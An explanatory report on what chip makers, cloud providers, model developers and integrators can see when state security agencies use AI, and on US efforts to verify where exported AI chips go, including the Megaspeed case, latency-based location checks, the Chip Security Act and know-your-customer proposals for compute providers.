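# Tracking AI compute and model access once they reach state security agencies

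## Who can see what when a security agency uses AI

Military, intelligence and police agencies use AI models to translate, search and summarise documents, write software and analyse intelligence. Most rely on outside suppliers for both chips and models. They buy chips, rent computing from a cloud company or pay for access to a private firm's model, often through a software contractor. Each supplier keeps records, mainly for billing and maintenance. Tracking a security agency's use of AI means working out what those records contain, who may read them, and which facts no supplier records.

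### Terms

*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, which a user can buy as hardware or rent by the hour. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power and a network. Developers use compute for *training*, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and *inference*, which means running the trained model to answer requests. Training produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run inference without the developer's help. Everyone else needs *model access*, the ability to send requests to a model, usually a copy run by a company. A *state security user* is a military, intelligence, police or internal security body, or a contractor acting for one.

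Two further terms, *end user* and *end use*, come from US export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, separates the parties to a sale on its application form. The purchaser makes the deal, an intermediate consignee takes possession of the goods in order to pass them on, and the ultimate consignee receives them abroad. The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and cannot be a forwarding agent or other intermediary. End use is what that person does with the goods, though UALR's *Code of Federal Regulations (CFR)*, a university's collection of export-control definitions, defines it as a detailed description of how the ultimate consignee intends to use them.

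These definitions suit shipped goods but fit rented computing badly, because the chips stay in the provider's building and only requests and results cross the border. They also leave out domestic agencies, since an end user in this sense is always abroad.

### Two situations

A government may want to deny a foreign security agency any access to its country's chips and models. When a domestic or allied agency is an accepted customer, the open question is whether it follows the law and the supplier's *usage policy*, the contract terms that list forbidden uses.

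When the customer may be a foreign security service, a supplier mostly needs to establish who the customer is. A supplier that discovers its customer is a front for a foreign army does not need to know what the army computes. But such a customer lies about its identity, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what computing providers could do for regulators, warns that customers can falsify much of the ordinary account information. For customers who rent on the largest scale, it points to "enhanced due diligence", a banking practice in which a bank may commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a firm.

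Once a supplier has accepted a security agency as a customer, the agency's name is on the contract, so even a perfect identity check adds nothing. The important thing is what officials do with the product, and they may lawfully keep that secret, usually with the supplier's prior agreement. A log that correctly identifies the customer but records no content may be enough for an export-control officer, but someone investigating whether a police force is misusing a model would learn almost nothing from it.

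### From the chip maker to the official

A supplier's records can cover up to five things: identity (who the customer is), volume (how much it uses), content (what it sends and gets back), purpose (what it wants the answer for), and effect (what happens in the world as a result). The records at each link of the chain usually cover the following.

| Link | Identity | Volume | Content | Purpose | Effect |
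|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Direct buyer; end customer only sometimes | Chips sold | No | Only as the buyer declares it | No |
| Data-centre operator | Tenant | Power, network traffic | No | No | No |
| Cloud account | Account holder and payer | Chip type and hours | Normally no | Only as the customer declares it | No |
| Model endpoint | Account behind each request | Requests and length of text | Yes, if the operator retains it | A guess from the content | No |
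| Integrator's application | Individual user | Each query | Yes | Often, from the project and its files | Rarely |
| Official and agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells directly to distributors, server makers, cloud companies and system integrators. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note in its annual accounts, public-sector bodies are among the indirect customers, who buy through these direct customers. The company reports revenue by the location of a customer's headquarters and cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from them traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. The use of an estimate suggests that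 Nvidia lacks a complete list of its end customers, although its sales staff may know more than the note shows.

A chip maker does not automatically gain a better view of how its chips are used after selling them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* presents diagnostics and performance monitoring as software for the customer's benefit, and distinguishes optional features that the user controls from a back door in the hardware.

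The same company often owns the data centre and runs the cloud service. When the data centre has a separate owner, that owner knows which cloud provider is its tenant and how much power the tenant draws, but has no reason to know the tenant's customers. Heim and colleagues used interviews with six commercial providers and published privacy policies to establish what cloud providers record. Providers have customers' names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and times of access. They record the type of hardware and hours of use for billing, and measure power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running properly. Some also log how hard each chip is working. Providers normally cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data, by design.

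These records differ in how easily a dishonest customer can falsify them. Heim and colleagues rate the billing data as very hard or impossible to alter. A customer can disguise its technical traces, though doing so would probably reduce performance, and can fake much of the personal information. A cloud company therefore knows how much computing a customer uses more reliably than it knows who the customer is, but it needs to know who the customer is to keep out a foreign security agency.

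Technical traces such as power use can also help distinguish training from inference. A very large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among the machines and little to or from the internet. Classifiers trained on one public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. But researchers had mostly generated such test jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial cloud, and Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. A more basic limit for a security agency is that the method can establish that an account is running inference, but not whether the model is processing intercepted calls or routine invoices.

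Content first becomes available at the model endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests. The company that runs the endpoint may not be the one that trained the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that its own staff own and operate, and developers cannot access those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and the answers. AWS recommends that customers switch on its logging tool, CloudTrail, to record user activity, so a detailed log of who did what may exist only if the customer chose to keep one.

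How long AWS itself keeps the text depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a model by the US developer Anthropic. Customers who use the newer Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 must accept human review, for which AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may read them. Customers can ask for an exemption from this review. Anthropic manages eligibility for the exemption, but it cannot carry out the review because it does not receive the prompts and answers.

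Most of the context gathers one step further on, in the integrator's application. An *integrator* is a contractor that builds another company's model into software for an agency. Palantir, a US firm, does this with its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, no employee of an outside model service can see prompts or answers, and the service discards both after replying. Access controls and audit tools sit inside the platform, where the customer organisation can use them to check on its own staff. (The promise of no retention is hard to square with the 30 days that AWS attaches to the Fable models, unless Palantir has an exemption or does without those models on Bedrock.)

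*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, based on conversations with people at Palantir, that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customised application. A developer that could see all the traffic to its model would therefore see the questions and answers, but not the database that supplied the documents or the screen that displayed the result.

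Only the official using the AI and the agency know first-hand why it is being used, and even they have incomplete knowledge of its effects. For example, an AI summary may go into a report, which informs a briefing that becomes one of several reasons for an arrest, without anyone recording the connection.

### Five forms of delivery

The same model can reach an agency in several ways, and the developer's view depends more on the route than on the model.

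A *commercial interface* is the developer's own website or its paid connection for programmers. The developer runs the model, knows the account, counts the requests and can read the text or have software scan it. The IARDC, which disciplines lawyers in Illinois, tells them in its guidance on AI tools to expect model providers to keep logs for abuse monitoring, often for 30 days. Developers have their best chance of finding a foreign security service among their users here, though the service is unlikely to register under its own name.

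A *government cloud* is a part of a commercial cloud that the operator sets apart for public bodies, with stricter security. If the cloud company runs the model there the way Bedrock does, the developer cannot see content or individual users, and has only any sales figures the cloud company passes on. This is because the model runs on another company's machines, not because the customer is a government. Anthropic sees just as little of a bank's use of Claude through ordinary Bedrock.

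An *air-gapped network* has no connection to the public internet, and intelligence agencies use air-gapped clouds for classified work. This adds a technical barrier to the contractual one. No usage data can flow back to the developer automatically, so the developer learns of something like a wrong answer only if a person chooses to report it. Anthropic restricts Claude Gov, its models for US national-security customers, to users in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. It therefore knows what kind of customer it has, but it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records. The cloud company is better placed to observe usage because it has to run the machines and plan their capacity.

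If the model runs on the agency's own servers, the cloud company can no longer see its use either. The developer still has a named customer, a licence and perhaps requests for technical support, but it cannot measure how much the agency uses the model. Microsoft (2025) describes this as typical of any software that customers run on their own machines.

With *downloaded weights*, the developer may not even know the agency's name. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to copy, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Palantir's *AIP architecture* includes Llama among the models an agency can use through the platform, alongside commercial ones such as GPT and Gemini. A developer may be able to count downloads from its own site, but it can't count the copies made from those downloads. A foreign security agency can get the weights as easily as a student can, so a government that wants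 to hinder it can control only the chips needed to run them.

The order has exceptions. If a customer negotiates zero retention on a commercial interface, the developer may have less text to examine than AWS holds on an ordinary Fable customer.

### One query, followed through

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency has 400 intercepted messages, about 20,000 words in all. She opens an integrator's application on an air-gapped classified cloud, selects the messages and asks for a summary that lists every meeting place. The application adds her instruction to the text and sends both to a model endpoint within the same cloud. Half a minute later, she copies the answer into a report. This route exists. Albergotti describes Claude as available for classified use through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's platform.

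The companies' records would probably hold the following.

- The chip maker has an invoice, perhaps two years old, for a large batch of chips that it sold to a server maker or to the cloud company. Nothing in its files dates from the day of the query.
- The cloud company has the account that paid, which may be the agency's or the integrator's, together with the time, the model and the amount of text processed. It has the messages themselves only if the contract lets it retain them.
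- The model developer has a contract and a note of which version it delivered. It has no trace of the query.
- The integrator's software has the analyst's user name, her instruction, the 400 messages and the answer. That log sits on the agency's network, so the integrator as a company can read it only through staff whom the agency has cleared and let in.

The agency has all of this, and its other files contain the reason for the interception, the legal basis for it and whatever happened at the meeting places.

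If the analyst had instead pasted the messages into a commercial interface, the developer would have the full text for as long as it kept its logs. It would still have to guess, in part, at the analyst's purpose. A few hundred short messages among a handful of people look much the same whether a judge authorised the interception, a police force acted without a judge's approval, or a law firm is reviewing a client's staff chat for a lawsuit.

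The volume of data an agency feeds into a model can indicate the scale of its surveillance. A unit that feeds in 400 messages a day is probably following only a few people, unlike one that feeds in 40 million. The cloud company's usage meters would show that difference immediately, but they would show the same high volume if the agency were using the model to translate its archive.

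## Checking where exported chips went: site inspections and location signals

Governments were checking on foreign buyers of weapons and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military applications, long before AI chips were sold. They ask the buyer to declare the end user and end use in writing, attach conditions to the export licence, and sometimes send an official to inspect. BIS uses the same method for chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The main aim is to catch *diversion*, which is when an exported item goes to a user or use that the government has not authorised.

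### What a seller has to find out

A licence application usually relies on an end-user statement, in which the buyer says what it will do with the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission. A front company can sign this statement as easily as a genuine buyer can. For larger licensed shipments to China, the EAR generally requires a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce.

The EAR also has two rules aimed at state security users. Under the military end-use rule, exporters need a licence to send certain listed goods to a military user in China and several other countries. Military users include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence bodies and any company whose work supports military end uses. The military-intelligence rule covers the intelligence branches of certain countries' armed forces, including China's, and applies to every item subject to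 the EAR, even office laptops. The most powerful AI chips already need a licence for China whoever the buyer is, so these rules matter more for older chips and ordinary servers.

Unless BIS has warned an exporter about a particular buyer, both rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. According to The National Law Review, knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking does not protect an exporter. BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make a seller stop and ask questions. They include a buyer who won't say what the goods are for, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, and a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre's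 refusal to answer creates a presumption of knowledge.

According to Mondaq, which publishes law-firm briefings, a civil fine for violating the EAR can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. The fine for a $100 million shipment of chips could be $200 million. A foreign data-centre operator also violates the EAR if it knowingly buys chips that someone exported without a required licence, even if the chips left the United States long before. But the knowledge standard depends on suspicion, and sellers have little reason to suspect a well-prepared front company.

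### What inspectors can see

BIS can check a buyer before or after the sale. In a *pre-licence check*, an official visits the company to see whether it exists and could plausibly use what it has ordered. In a *post-shipment verification*, the official visits the declared address to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. In the early 2020s, BIS did on the order of a thousand checks a year across all kinds of goods, with about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who have studied chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, noted that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

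China's Ministry of Commerce arranges site visits there and sends its own officials along, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot visit a company on its own. In October 2022, after long delays, BIS adopted a timetable. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to add the company to its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it. After another 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List, which imposes additional licence requirements on any export in which the company takes part. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies go on the Entity List. The threat of listing gives a Chinese company a reason to press its government to allow a visit, but does not stop the company from hiding evidence beforehand.

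The United States has more experience tracking exported weapons than exported chips. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks arms that companies sell abroad under licence, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors arms that the US government supplies to other governments. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in specially tracked equipment sent to Ukraine. Equipment is unusually hard to count in a war zone, though, and more staff might have helped.

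In a 2022 report on equipment for Central American security forces, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had not evaluated whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose. In another report that year, on support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen, GAO said that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use. Officials would find it harder to learn how an agency used servers than how an army used bombs, because bombs leave visible damage.

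In a server hall, an inspector can count the machines, compare serial numbers with the invoice and see whether the power is on. This shows that the chips were in the building that day, but not who logs in or from which country. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. An inspector visiting those data centres that week could have found every chip in place.

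### How many chips went astray

Nobody has a complete count of smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press accounts and other scattered evidence.

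Prosecutions give firmer evidence about fewer cases. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a government statement cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Prosecutors accuse one defendant, a co-founder of the large US server maker Super Micro, of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is true, a check on Nvidia's direct customer would have found a well-known American company and no obvious reason for concern.

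Countries along the route can also lose track of the goods. In March 2025 the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said his government did not know for certain whether the servers in a fraud case had stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). Later that month Malaysia was reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips under pressure from Washington (Lim, 2025). In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to encourage insiders, who may know where a shipment is really going even when its papers are in order, to report chip smuggling (NTD, 2026).

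The evidence about China's armed forces comes mostly from their own procurement notices. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 public contracts that military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify were designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx. These purchases came before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. In January 2024 Reuters reported on later tender documents, which showed that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under US export restrictions, bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023, and that a military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s and one of the newer H100s.

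These notices show that military buyers wanted American chips and that some restricted buyers could still get them. They are a poor guide to how many chips were bought, because an army has no reason to advertise its most sensitive purchases. The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips covers all Chinese buyers, so it does not show how many went to security agencies.

### Megaspeed and the problem of tracing ownership

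Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. US investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them in overseas data centres. The case shows how hard it can be to establish who a customer is buying for, even when the seller knows the customer's name.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* reports that the group sold the subsidiary in March 2023 to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, joined the board on 6 March, and the company was renamed Megaspeed the next day. In November she left the board, and Swiftdata, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, became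 Megaspeed's owner.

Anyone who looked up Megaspeed after that would have found a local company with a local owner, though Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Huang remained its chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. Megaspeed says she did not leave until August 2025. A check limited to directors and shareholders would have missed her for most of that time.

Megaspeed's accounts also raised questions. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million going into investments in 2024, so Megaspeed can hardly have paid cash for most of the new assets. Leases or supplier credit could explain the difference. If so, an investigator would want to know who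 provided them.

Thairath, a Thai newspaper, cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showing that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips since 2023, or around 136,000 units. A Bloomberg investigation, reported by Tom's Hardware, found gaps between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data-centre capacity it declared. An exporter can make that comparison without visiting the data centres, since any chips that exceed the available space and power must be somewhere else or not yet in use.

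The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department cited in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS officials and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Huang.

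A day before that visit, Huang had resigned as a director of VFO International Group, a Hong Kong firm that began in health and beauty and later supplied computer parts. The Straits Times found 105 entries for VFO in commercial trade records, 90 of which listed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as the buyer. Another 13 showed equipment going from the Indonesian subsidiary to VFO. One shipment can produce several entries, so these figures are not shipment counts. Huang had already transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale, another British Virgin Islands company, whose ultimate owner remains unknown. Linden Vale and Huang Le Limited list the same address, but a great many companies on the islands use it, so the match suggests a possible link without proving one.

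Physical inspections have not established where exported chips end up either. An October 2025 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office recounts a press report that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Chips may be left in boxes because the data hall is unfinished or because someone plans to ship them to China.

In 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). A senior official told The Straits Times anonymously that police found server racks that looked unused and no AI chips (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. This is one person's account, and the empty racks do not show that the chips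 left the country, since Megaspeed also rented space on an industrial estate outside Jakarta.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that outsiders could verify would show where the chips are, but not who has been renting them.

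The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the on-site check (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). The US departments' statement a week earlier had disclosed no charges. Singapore has barred Huang from re-entering the country (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). After the US listing, Singapore's prime minister said that the country's own investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police can act only if they suspect a breach of Singaporean law, such as fraud.

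US officials also suspect Huang of passing information to Beijing. The Chinese government calls the espionage allegations unfounded, and AsiaOne reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry denied ever investigating her for links to Chinese intelligence. Even if she did pass information, that would not show that a Chinese security agency had used the chips, and the public allegations about computing concern Chinese companies.

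### Conditions on sales to the Gulf and China

The US government can demand information as a condition of approving a sale. In May 2025 it reached agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on large exports of advanced chips, which Mondaq says came with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of end users. That November the Commerce Department authorised two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

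Both buyers have open ties to their governments. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up Humain. The worry in Washington was that chips or computing would pass from these companies to China. Commerce's announcement did not describe the required reports in detail, so it is unclear whether they would reveal anything about use by Emirati or Saudi security agencies.

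In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. BIS set out the conditions in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment, and China may receive no more than half the volume sold to US customers. Chinese buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

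Officials can use records in the United States to check the test results and compliance with the volume limit. To check whether the chips are being used for military purposes, they would have to rely on the buyer's word and on visits that the Chinese government arranges. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, so these checks may have become less pressing.

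### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Site inspections are expensive and show only where chips were on the day of the visit. Engineers have proposed repeating the check remotely by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and measures the time for the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip must be within 1,000 km. In general:

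maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than light-speed travel allows. Radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much nearer than the limit. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area further, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

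Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Confirming that chips are in Hanoi is harder, because the Chinese border is only about 150 km from the city. The server would have to be close by and the reply would have to arrive in about a millisecond, so a slow router could make a data centre fail the test even if its chips were in Hanoi.

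If someone extracts the secret key, another computer near the landmark server can respond in the chip's place. A chip without power or an internet connection does not respond, so inspectors have a reason to visit but don't know where to go. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would not have detected the Chinese engineers in Malaysia.

Nvidia has built software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers would be able to install it voluntarily, and that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement covered neoclouds,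 and it is unclear whether the requirement will apply to other foreign buyers, such as a ministry that owns its servers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such checks a legal requirement. Its sponsors are Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican who introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. An amendment from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before they left the country.

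The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible text in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce chooses the mechanism, and it need not be electronic. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists similar options:

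- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it has kept secure control of the chips and can account for all of them
- location checks through a landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

The certification option would suit a large American cloud company that owns data centres abroad, but it would leave the government relying on the company's own records. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the concern applies to any announced inspection. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion to restricted users, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting it.

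The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that by July senators were preparing to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. By November the Trump administration had discussed this and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include all three in the final defence package, Eastland reports. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for more than half a century. If the one-year deadline survives, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027.

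Chip companies have questioned whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but doesn't show that the software works when a customer tries to cheat.

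Another objection is that building secret controls into chips would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit. Nvidia made this argument in its 2025 statement against back doors and kill switches, adding that such controls would damage trust in American technology. It published the statement days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

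The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or *geofencing* (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). A company could apparently still add them by choice.

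The group has a stronger case on privacy. A location check requires a signed reply and a clock, but not access to the customer's data or the ability to turn the chip off. Even so, badly written software that communicates with an outside server can let an attacker in, and for some customers the location is secret. An allied defence ministry may not want an American company to know which building holds its intelligence servers.

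A former congressman opposes the bill on commercial grounds in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a real warning, but the Huawei figures are less persuasive because they describe sales inside China, where buyers already face US restrictions on the best chips. Location checks would mostly apply in other countries.

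A landmark server cannot reach chips that an allied agency keeps on an air-gapped network. The bill's option of on-site audits would still be available if the agency agreed to let auditors in.

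## Identifying the customers of rented computing, 2022 to 2025

The export controls that the US government introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them. A Chinese firm, or a front company for the Chinese army, could open an account with a cloud provider and use the chips over the internet. The provider needed no licence unless it knew of certain weapons or military-intelligence uses, and it had no duty to find out who the customer was.

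The gap dates to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company that had asked whether the Export Administration Regulations covered cloud computing. BIS advised that a firm providing computing capacity does not ship goods, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the regulations. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of the customer's results. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be an export. A provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the company had told BIS that providers cannot see which applications their customers run, so few providers would know if their service was being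 used this way.

In 2014 someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) whether the same advice applied to programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading. According to *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), the law firm Morgan Lewis's note on the reply, BIS reaffirmed that purely cloud-based services generally fall outside the export rules, though some common practices of cloud companies could make them subject to those rules.

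Neither opinion got much attention until the chips themselves were restricted. In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to stop anyone in China or Macau from using controlled chips remotely.

### The know-your-customer proposal of October 2023

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim opposed a general ban and instead proposed applying banking's *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks to compute providers. These checks require banks to verify who a customer is before and during the relationship.

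1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total computing operations, at about the amount that developers use to train the largest models of the day.
2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing, and converts them into operations. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50% and then 80% of the threshold.
3. Before crossing the threshold, the customer has to prove its identity. It supplies incorporation papers, a list of directors, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its *beneficial owners*, the people who really control the firm or hold at least 25% of it. The provider checks these details against government registries.
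4. The customer outlines what it wants the computing for, and where relevant the provider looks into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
5. The provider compares the customer with a "high-risk" profile that the government has drawn up, and reports a match. Warning signs could include a place on the Entity List, funding of unclear origin, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's best models need.
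6. The provider keeps watching for changes in use, and officials can direct it to suspend the service.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban because renting leaves the supplier with more control than selling does. The US government cannot recall a chip or measure its use once it is in China, but a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They proposed barring only companies on the Entity List from computing above the threshold, and expected a wider ban to push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips or less regulated providers. But cutting off an account does not undo its earlier use. A customer that has finished training a model can download the weights and close the account itself.

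One objection was cost, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim replied that banks have to check every customer, while their scheme would affect only a handful. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost an estimated $50 million, and few customers spend that much.

The same high threshold makes the scheme a poor way to find security agencies. Egan and Heim designed it for companies that develop new models and excluded inference. A foreign intelligence service that rents a few hundred chips to run an existing model on intercepted messages would never reach the threshold, so nobody would check its identity. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses and impose much of the cost that the proposal was meant to avoid.

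### The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump had already directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, in response to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that industry resistance stalled the work early in the Biden administration. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 revived it and added a duty to report large training runs.

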